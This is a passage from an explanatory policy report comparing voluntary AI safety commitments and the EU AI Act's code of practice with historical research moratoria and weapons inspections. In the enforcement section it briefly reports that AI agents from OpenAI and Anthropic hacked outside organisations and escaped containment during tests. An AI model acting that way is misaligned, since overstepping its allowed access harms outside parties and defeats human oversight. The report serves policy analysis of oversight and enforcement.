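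The commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 came closer to a slowdown than the 2026 agreements did. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI of China, and four joined later. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. None of the 2026 agreements contains such a conditional promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has reached them.

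The Seoul signers were also due to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, compared with twenty signers. The deadline had some effect, since several of the twelve had published nothing before Seoul, but a large minority of signers missed it and faced no penalty.

The clearest public accusation of a breach came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind. They objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety testing at the same time. Google, which had published a short report about three weeks after the release, said it was meeting its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and the dispute ended without a ruling.

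### Does law follow?

Defenders of voluntary terms call them a first step towards law. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was never meant to be the only thing the industry would do. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

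There is a good argument for starting with a voluntary accord. The six companies agreed a text within days, faster than any legislature works. Trying out audits voluntarily would show which ones catch anything before a law makes them compulsory, and companies that already pay for audits have less reason to fight a law that makes their competitors pay too. The accord has also become firmer, gaining deadlines within ten weeks.

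The record since 2023 partly supports this argument. Law followed the first White House commitments three months later, when President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI. The order applied mainly to government agencies, but it also required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. That gave the government a small part of the information an inspector would need to verify a training cap. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Congress had not put the requirements into a statute, which would have been much harder to undo.

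California offers the defenders a better example. In September 2025 it passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The Seoul signers had promised much of this voluntarily, so the law turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter a company that expected to make billions by cheating. A company may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

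At the federal level, voluntary terms have mostly led to more voluntary terms. In June 2026, Trump signed an order under which companies may give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The government can't use the review to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). When the accord followed in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Four of the companies that promised outside testing in July 2023 promised outside assessment again more than three years later.

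Critics of the accord think only law will work. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the public should put so much faith in self-policing when models are already hacking outside systems. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race that pushes companies towards unsafe decisions.

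The defenders' case also has a gap when applied to a slowdown. Both the Biden order and SB 53 mostly made companies disclose or formalise things that the leading ones were already willing to do. Slowing down costs a company far more than publishing a framework, and no group of companies has yet adopted a shared limit on pace that a legislature could copy. The closest example is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which applies only to Anthropic and which Anthropic can drop whenever it chooses. Europe, meanwhile, passed its AI law first, in 2024, and then asked companies to help write the code that explains how to comply.

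## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. General-purpose models can do many tasks, and include Claude and the models behind ChatGPT. The Act states most of the duties in a few lines each, and a code of practice describes in detail how a company can meet them. About a thousand people took part in writing the code, so it shows what a large multi-stakeholder forum can do when a law supports its work.

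### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, opened the drafting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, led four working groups. One of the experts was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned about AI's dangers. More than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including AI developers, small businesses, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

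Participants could comment on each draft and speak in meetings, but the experts decided what went in, and nobody voted. The AI developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Campaign groups such as Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave the companies that would have to follow the code better access than everyone else.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on July 10, 2025. The final text came ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties took effect. Companies had little to gain by stalling further, because the Act let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by August 2.

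### What the law requires and what signing adds

The duties come from the AI Act and apply whether or not a company signs the code. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

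The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The 100,000-chip training run described in the first section would cross that threshold in about three days. Crossing it is legal, but the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will do so, and the extra duties then apply.

Signing the code is voluntary. A signer can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, at least until official European standards replace it. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties, and the European Commission judges whether it has. The Commission says that enforcement for signers will focus on whether they follow the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises. It can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not for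 breaking the code itself.

| Position | Companies | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI | They can use the code to show compliance |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | It must show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways |
| Refused | Meta | It must show compliance with everything in other ways |

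The count of signatories comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. There were 26 on the first day, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Several very small firms have since left the list and a few others have joined. The big Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, aren't on it.

### What the safety chapter makes a developer do

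The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, has much to do with a slowdown. Most of its ten commitments require a company to document something.

| What a signer has to do | Could it slow development? |
|---|---|
| Write a safety framework that defines levels of risk and estimates when its models will reach the next one | No, it is a document |
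| Test each model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation | A little, because tests take time |
| Bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions | A little, mostly just before release |
| Continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable | Yes, it could stop a model |
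| Protect the model against misuse and theft | Indirectly, by taking staff and money |
| Send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale in Europe | No, since the company doesn't have to wait for approval |
| Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Not directly |

The commitments also cover how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signer must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The people given these jobs must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. An outsider could check most of this from an organisation chart and a budget, but would learn little from them about whether the company listens to the people in these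 jobs.

The commitment to continue only if the risks are acceptable is the one that resembles a slowdown. It covers development as well as release, so a signer that found an unacceptable risk halfway through training would have to reduce it before continuing. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments. The code improves on Seoul because a regulator reads the criteria and can object that they don't satisfy the Act.

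The commitment also applies to each model separately. A company whose models all passed its tests could train a new one every month, and the AI Office would have no grounds under the code to object to the pace.

### Did industry weaken the text, or does it overreach?

The drafts of the code give some support to critics on both sides. Those who say industry weakened it can point to several changes.

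| Subject | In the drafts | In the final code | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | The first draft listed it as a systemic risk of its own | It appears only as one possible source of loss of control and one ability to consider | Developers |
| Large-scale discrimination | A main risk in the first two drafts, and optional in the third | Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination isn't among the four they always have to test for | Developers in March, then rights groups in part |
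| Protection for whistleblowers | A separate commitment in the third draft | Part of a measure on healthy risk culture | Roughly neutral |
| Number of safety commitments | 16 in the third draft | 10 | Developers a little, since much of the cut came from merging |

The first change matters most for a slowdown. In November 2024, almost two years before Amodei made the same argument, the experts proposed that companies treat faster AI development as a danger in itself. If the final text had kept this proposal, every signer would have had to say how much automation of its own research it considered acceptable. Instead, a company can address the subject as part of its work on loss of control, without giving any view on speed. Lobbying is hard to prove as the cause, because the experts received thousands of comments and some researchers thought the evidence for that risk was weak at the time.

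Trade groups objected throughout the spring of 2025 to compulsory outside evaluation, but it remained in the code as the default. A company can skip it if the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The field has so few evaluators that the second exception could apply often.

Meta made the opposite complaint when it refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act." xAI made a similar complaint about the copyright chapter, while rights holders said the chapter did too little for them.

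Meta has a point about outside evaluation. The Act requires companies to test their models but mentions independent external testing only as something to use where appropriate, whereas the code makes it the normal practice. Signing is voluntary, which is the usual reply to this objection, but that reply is only partly convincing because the Commission needs some standard for judging companies that don't sign. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in Europe, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in another way. If so, a company that refuses to sign still has to do most of what is in the code.

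The code's drafts narrowed the range of risks it covers, but its requirements for handling those risks stayed fairly demanding. It would do less to slow AI development than the first draft, and even that draft set no limit on the pace of development.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. During that year, AI Office staff discussed each company's practices informally in what the office calls technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office still prefers to start with informal talks and uses its formal powers when those aren't enough.

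The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from Europe. The largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion. If the company thought it had an even chance of getting caught, a fine that size would deter it from cheating for a gain of less than €600 million. The fine is far larger than California's $1 million, but small compared with what a lead in AI might be worth. Losing the European market would cost the company €8 billion a year, so an order to withdraw a model is the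 stronger threat.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wouldn't name the companies that received them. She said the questions covered how the companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can then be fined for not answering.

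Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations that summer. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these were insufficient and sent formal requests. Members of the Act's scientific panel of independent experts added their own questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, confirms that the Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

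The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered a model off the market under these rules yet. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, which is some evidence that the law has affected conduct. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have notified the EU without the Act.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as December 2027 for most of these rules and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on schedule, though companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into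 line with the Act.

### Does the Act cover a model in the laboratory?

The investigation may settle how far the Act applies before a model is released, which matters a great deal for any slowdown. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents, since the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would make little sense if the law ignored everything before release.

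If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could act on a finished product but not on the training run that made it. A company could also use a powerful new model purely for its own research for months, with few or no obligations to the AI Office for that model until release. Amodei's speed limit is meant to slow this kind of internal use. Signers of the code have promised to assess risks throughout development, but the Commission could struggle to enforce any promise that goes further than the Act.

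Another weak point is the AI Office's ability to check what companies tell it. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Uuk 2026). The groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results. For example, the EU has no register of chips and no meters in American data centres, so it mostly learns that a company has crossed the 10^25 threshold when the company says so.

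Staffing is also thin. According to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, the enforcement team that the EU introduced in July has 38 people and must cover every provider that sells in Europe. By comparison, METR has six people working inside Anthropic alone. The scientific panel adds 60 experts, but they advise part-time and don't run inspections.

### The part that a legislature supplied

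The forum did useful work that a parliament would have done badly. Legislators wrote that companies must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and in under ten months the experts and participants turned that into tests, deadlines and named responsibilities. Most of the leading Western developers accepted the result.

The code's text would have little force on its own. Much of it resembles what companies promised at Seoul, where signers who missed the deadline faced no penalty. The code has more force because the AI Act gives a regulator the right to demand information and to punish companies that don't comply. Meta, for example, didn't sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026 and has no obligations under it. Meta didn't sign the code either, but it must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act that applies to its models.

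The experts in the forum could only explain duties that the legislature had adopted, and the European Parliament and the member states never adopted a cap on training or a limit on the speed of development. A forum on slowing AI could write definitions and tests in much the same way, and perhaps as quickly, but a legislature would still have to adopt the limit itself. The EU's legislature can bind a developer only to the extent that the developer wants to sell in Europe.

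## The moratorium on recombinant DNA research

The EU's code drew its force from a law, but American biologists had no such law in 1974 when they paused part of their own field because they feared it might be dangerous. The pause is the best-known case of researchers stopping their own work, and as far as anyone knows, they all complied. In 1976, the agency that funded most of their research turned their precautions into rules.

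### The letter of July 1974

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to do this with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. The bacterium she meant to use, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course she attended, called Berg to object, and she dropped the experiment.

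By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco had found a practical way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria. Other laboratories asked for their plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into a bacterium. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some requests came from scientists planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, asked Berg to lead a committee.

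The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would create plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. They also urged scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but didn't ask them to stop.

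The signers admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk." They asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

Anthropic's standard for a credible pause requires its trigger, end and adjudicator to be specified, and the Berg letter only partly meets it. The letter specified exactly what to stop. However, it named nobody to judge a breach, and it tied the end of the pause to "some resolution of the outstanding questions," which is vague, though the planned meeting gave everyone a date to wait for.

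### What the Asilomar conference settled

The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, the organisers invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists. The rest included a few lawyers and 16 reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

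The participants concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with safety measures matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from microbes that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, disinfectant, no eating or smoking |
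| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Low air pressure to keep microbes in, and weakened bacteria |
| High | Making a very dangerous microbe resistant to antibiotics | Air locks, showers, filtered exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |
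| Too great for now | Copying toxin genes, or DNA from highly dangerous microbes | None adequate, so scientists should wait |

The meeting's best idea was to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so any that escaped should die out. The participants expected such strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude" and agreed to share them freely. They admitted that their first estimates of risk would be partly intuitive, and they expected to tighten or relax the precautions as they learned more. The scale let them do that without renegotiating the whole arrangement.

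The organisers kept the agenda narrow. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how David Baltimore, one of the signers, opened the conference by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but didn't. One session covered law and social effects. Almost everyone at the conference came from science, law or the press.

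The conference also avoided the subject of money. In November 1974, four months into the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method, with Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Berg knew about the application, but most of the participants did not. The application broke no promise, because the pause covered experiments, not licensing. But Cohen and Boyer had both signed the letter asking others to wait, and the patent gave them a possible financial interest in what happened next.

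### Why the pause held

The pause lasted seven months in its original form, so complying with it delayed a laboratory's work but did not end a line of research. Everyone could tell which experiments it covered. The field was small enough for its leaders to know most of the people who could do the work. Cohen and Boyer, who were furthest ahead, had signed, so other laboratories did not have to pause while the leaders continued. Requests for plasmids also gave the suppliers some idea of what other laboratories were planning, much as chip sales can reveal who is preparing to train a large AI model.

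The last reason is that most American laboratories in the field depended on NIH funding. The letter had no legal force, but it publicly asked NIH to write rules. A biologist who ignored it would have had to explain that to the people deciding on their next grant.

Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but the other conditions are mostly missing. A cap on training runs would be as clear as the letter's two categories, but an agreement on "pacing" would be less clear. Nobody knows whether a useful slowdown would take months or decades, and no single funder supports all the companies.

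Cook-Deegan knows of no breach during the voluntary phase, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed." But no one inspected laboratories, so a breach would have become known only if a colleague talked or the scientist published the result. Because biologists build careers on published papers that describe their methods, a secret experiment was much less rewarding. An AI company can profit from a new method without publishing it.

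### Rules attached to grants

As soon as the conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. In mid-1976, NIH published full guidelines, which banned some experiments and set containment levels for others. The guidelines are still a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026), so an institution that accepts NIH money also accepts them.

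The first known breach came within a year. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, began copying the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. He apparently didn't know he needed both approval and certification. His laboratory learned of the mistake on February 4, but Yi reports that it kept working with the bacteria before destroying them in March. In May the laboratory's leaders announced that they had copied the gene. They said they had used a permitted plasmid and didn't mention the breach, which Science revealed on September 30, after rumours had spread.

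That was more than eight months after the experiments began. The 1974 pause lasted only seven months, so a breach that took as long to emerge would have come to light after the pause ended. The absence of known breaches is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it appears, although some sign of a breach would probably have surfaced in the fifty years since.

UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action. The plasmid turned out to be safer than the permitted ones. Two other cases show that NIH money could still hurt people who got into trouble over the rules:

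- Charles Thomas of Harvard had followed the safety rules, but an environmental group found that NIH had no signed agreement covering his work. He lost the use of his recombinant DNA grants for five months before investigators cleared him.
- Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980, deliberately breaking both these guidelines and the rules on human experiments. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to certain new proposals.

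The penalties were real but uneven, since Thomas suffered more for missing paperwork than UCSF did for a forbidden experiment.

Private companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that companies complied voluntarily. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the strictest containment. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, avoided this requirement by having chemists build an artificial version of the gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. In 1978 it produced human insulin before its academic rivals. Its method was legal and probably safer, because an artificial gene can't carry unknown fragments of a virus. A rule on AI training could also push companies towards methods it doesn't cover, and those might not be safer.

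Some cities went further than NIH. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium in 1976. In early 1977 it replaced the moratorium with an ordinance that applied the NIH rules to everyone in the city, including private companies. Over several years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

A condition on a grant binds only people who need the grant. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no public agency has the leverage over them that NIH had over biologists. Governments could attach conditions to their AI contracts, or require the few suppliers of advanced chips to attach conditions to sales. Conditions on chip sales would be much harder for a developer to refuse.

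### Three pauses on gain-of-function research

Biologists and the US government have since paused research that gives microbes new or stronger abilities, known as gain-of-function research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the first two pauses.

In late 2011 a US advisory board reviewed two studies that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread between humans. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both studies, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers ended it themselves, saying that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. The US government published its framework for funding this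 work the following month.

The government imposed the second pause. In 2014 federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. That October the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause was meant to last until the government adopted a new policy, which it did in December 2017.

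The third is still in force. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, turns part of that suspension into a lasting funding ban. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls under the ban, and a new independent body must review borderline projects. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, so if it picks them at random, a false declaration has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited each year. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

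The policy also applies to some research the government doesn't fund, because institutions with federal funding must report dangerous research they do with other money. Stopping privately funded research altogether would take a new law.

The review body was due by October 18 and the agencies' guidance by November 17, but the government does not appear to have announced either. The 2025 suspension continues until both are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. NIH separately plans to replace its 1976 guidelines with a policy on all biological hazards, and took comments on a draft until October 19.

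The new ban is much harder to interpret than the Berg letter. It covers any microbe and seven broad kinds of outcome, if the work could have "significant negative societal consequences." Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying it could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

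The table applies the four tests of binding to all of these measures.

| Measure | Written duty? | Outside check? | Cost of a breach? | Changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, 1974 | A precise request | None | Reputation | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Asilomar statement, 1975 | Advice only | None | Reputation | Yes, mostly through NIH |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Yes, for institutions with NIH money | Local committees and NIH | Loss of grants | Yes |
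| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | A promise by 39 researchers | None | Reputation | Apparently |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Yes, for federally funded work | Funding agencies | Loss of funding | Yes, apart from exempted work |
| 2025 order and 2026 policy | Yes, but loosely defined | Reviews and audits, once they begin | Up to five years without funding | Yes, 40 projects stopped |

### Self-restraint or pre-emption?

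Imperiale and Casadevall call Asilomar "a remarkable success story." Scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, wrote rules, and relaxed them when the danger proved smaller than they had feared. The research later produced human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. On this reading, experts can restrain themselves, and can adjust their own rules faster than a legislature could.

Critics argue that the scientists acted first so that nobody else would regulate them. Berg later wrote that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). Admirers see the same result as an advantage. *Pathogen Security*, for example, credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by being proactive. Critics and admirers largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether outsiders should have had more say.

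The strategy didn't keep the public out for long. By 1977 protesters were disrupting scientific meetings, and Berg told a senator that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous," according to Distillations. James Watson, who had also signed the letter, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response." It is unclear how much the scientists' early action helped defeat the bills in Congress, because growing evidence that the experiments were safe had also weakened the case for a law.

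That evidence limits how much we can infer about AI from this case. The biologists never had to sustain their pause for years, or while evidence of danger grew and rivals stood to make billions. But they did ask a government agency to write the rules, which it could enforce on most of the field, whereas the companies that signed the White House Accord are still writing their own.

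## Weapons inspections: missiles, chemical plants and biological laboratories

Biologists trusted one another to observe the DNA moratorium, but rival governments have rarely been willing to rely on trust when it comes to weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto missile bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments opened private chemical plants to international inspectors. Governments also spent six years trying and failing to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

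### A missile factory with Americans at the gate

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The On-Site Inspection Agency, the US body that ran the inspections, lists 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones in its status report *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). Crews burned the missiles, blew them up or cut them in half while the other side's inspectors watched. The owner could first remove and keep the nuclear device. The treaty limited missiles and launchers, which are big enough to count, but not the number of warheads.

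| Kind of visit, to June 1994 | What inspectors did | American visits | Soviet and Russian visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked the numbers each side had declared | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site had stopped banned work | 100 | 27 |
| Quota | Visited a listed site at short notice | 105 | 105 |

The treaty allowed each side 20 quota visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for the next five. By June 1994 that came to 105 visits each, and both sides had used them all. Neither side had to give a reason for a quota visit, and making one did not imply an accusation.

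Destroying missiles would have achieved little if a factory could secretly make more. The difficult case was Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city whose plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant by rail in similar canisters. Under the compromise described in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 American inspectors could live outside the plant for as long as 13 years, watch its gates day and night and patrol its perimeter, but could not go inside.

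Inspectors measured any vehicle that might hold a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan then measured the missile's second stage through the canister. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and an SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so the check relied on a difference of 20 centimetres. As a backup, the inspectors could also pick a missile eight times a year and have its canister opened. If 100 missiles left in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have an 8% chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be 58%.

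Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans at Votkinsk used 28 cameras and an infrared scanner, while the Soviets at Magna used only four cameras and a long striped pole. The pole was adequate because the inspectors had to check whether a vehicle was big enough to hold a missile.

The United States had asked for much more in March 1987, when it proposed inspections at "any time and place". The Soviet side surprised the Americans by accepting, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the talks. Mikhail Gorbachev offered deeper checks than Washington was prepared for. American officials then had to consider giving Soviet inspectors the same rights in American weapons plants and intelligence sites. By the end of the summer they had dropped the demand, and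 the treaty limited inspections to listed places.

The arrangement survived one serious dispute. In March 1990 Soviet officials, who had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready, sent three missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them. The inspectors measured the railcars by hand and had one canister opened, and the US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure. By the end of the month CargoScan was running, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. The inspectors had several ways to check the same missile, so they could still carry out some checks during the few weeks without X-rays.

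### How American and Russian inspections ended

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired on May 31, 2001, though the ban itself had no end date. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the American account, as given in the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, Russia tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. In this account, Russia used tests that were each legal to develop a missile the treaty banned.

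Russia first denied the missile existed and later said it couldn't fly that far. In December 2018 it refused to let the Americans inspect the missile, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018). The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019. President Trump had also complained about China, which had never joined and was free to build the same class of missile.

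The INF Treaty inspections might not have caught the 9M729 missile even if they had continued. Inspectors visited only listed sites, and nobody can tell a missile's exact range by looking at it.

Inspections continued under other treaties until 2020. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. They halted the inspections during the pandemic. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States saw no sign that Russia had broken out of the limits, but for three years in a row it reported that it couldn't confirm without inspections that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

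When the treaty expired in February 2026, inspectors had no limits left to verify. On November 19 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable.

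Russia stopped cooperating because of a war unrelated to how well the inspections worked. American arms transfers to Taiwan likewise led China not to follow up its November 2023 arms-control talks with the United States. Inspections of AI laboratories would be just as vulnerable to unrelated disputes.

### Chemical plants, and the companies that own them

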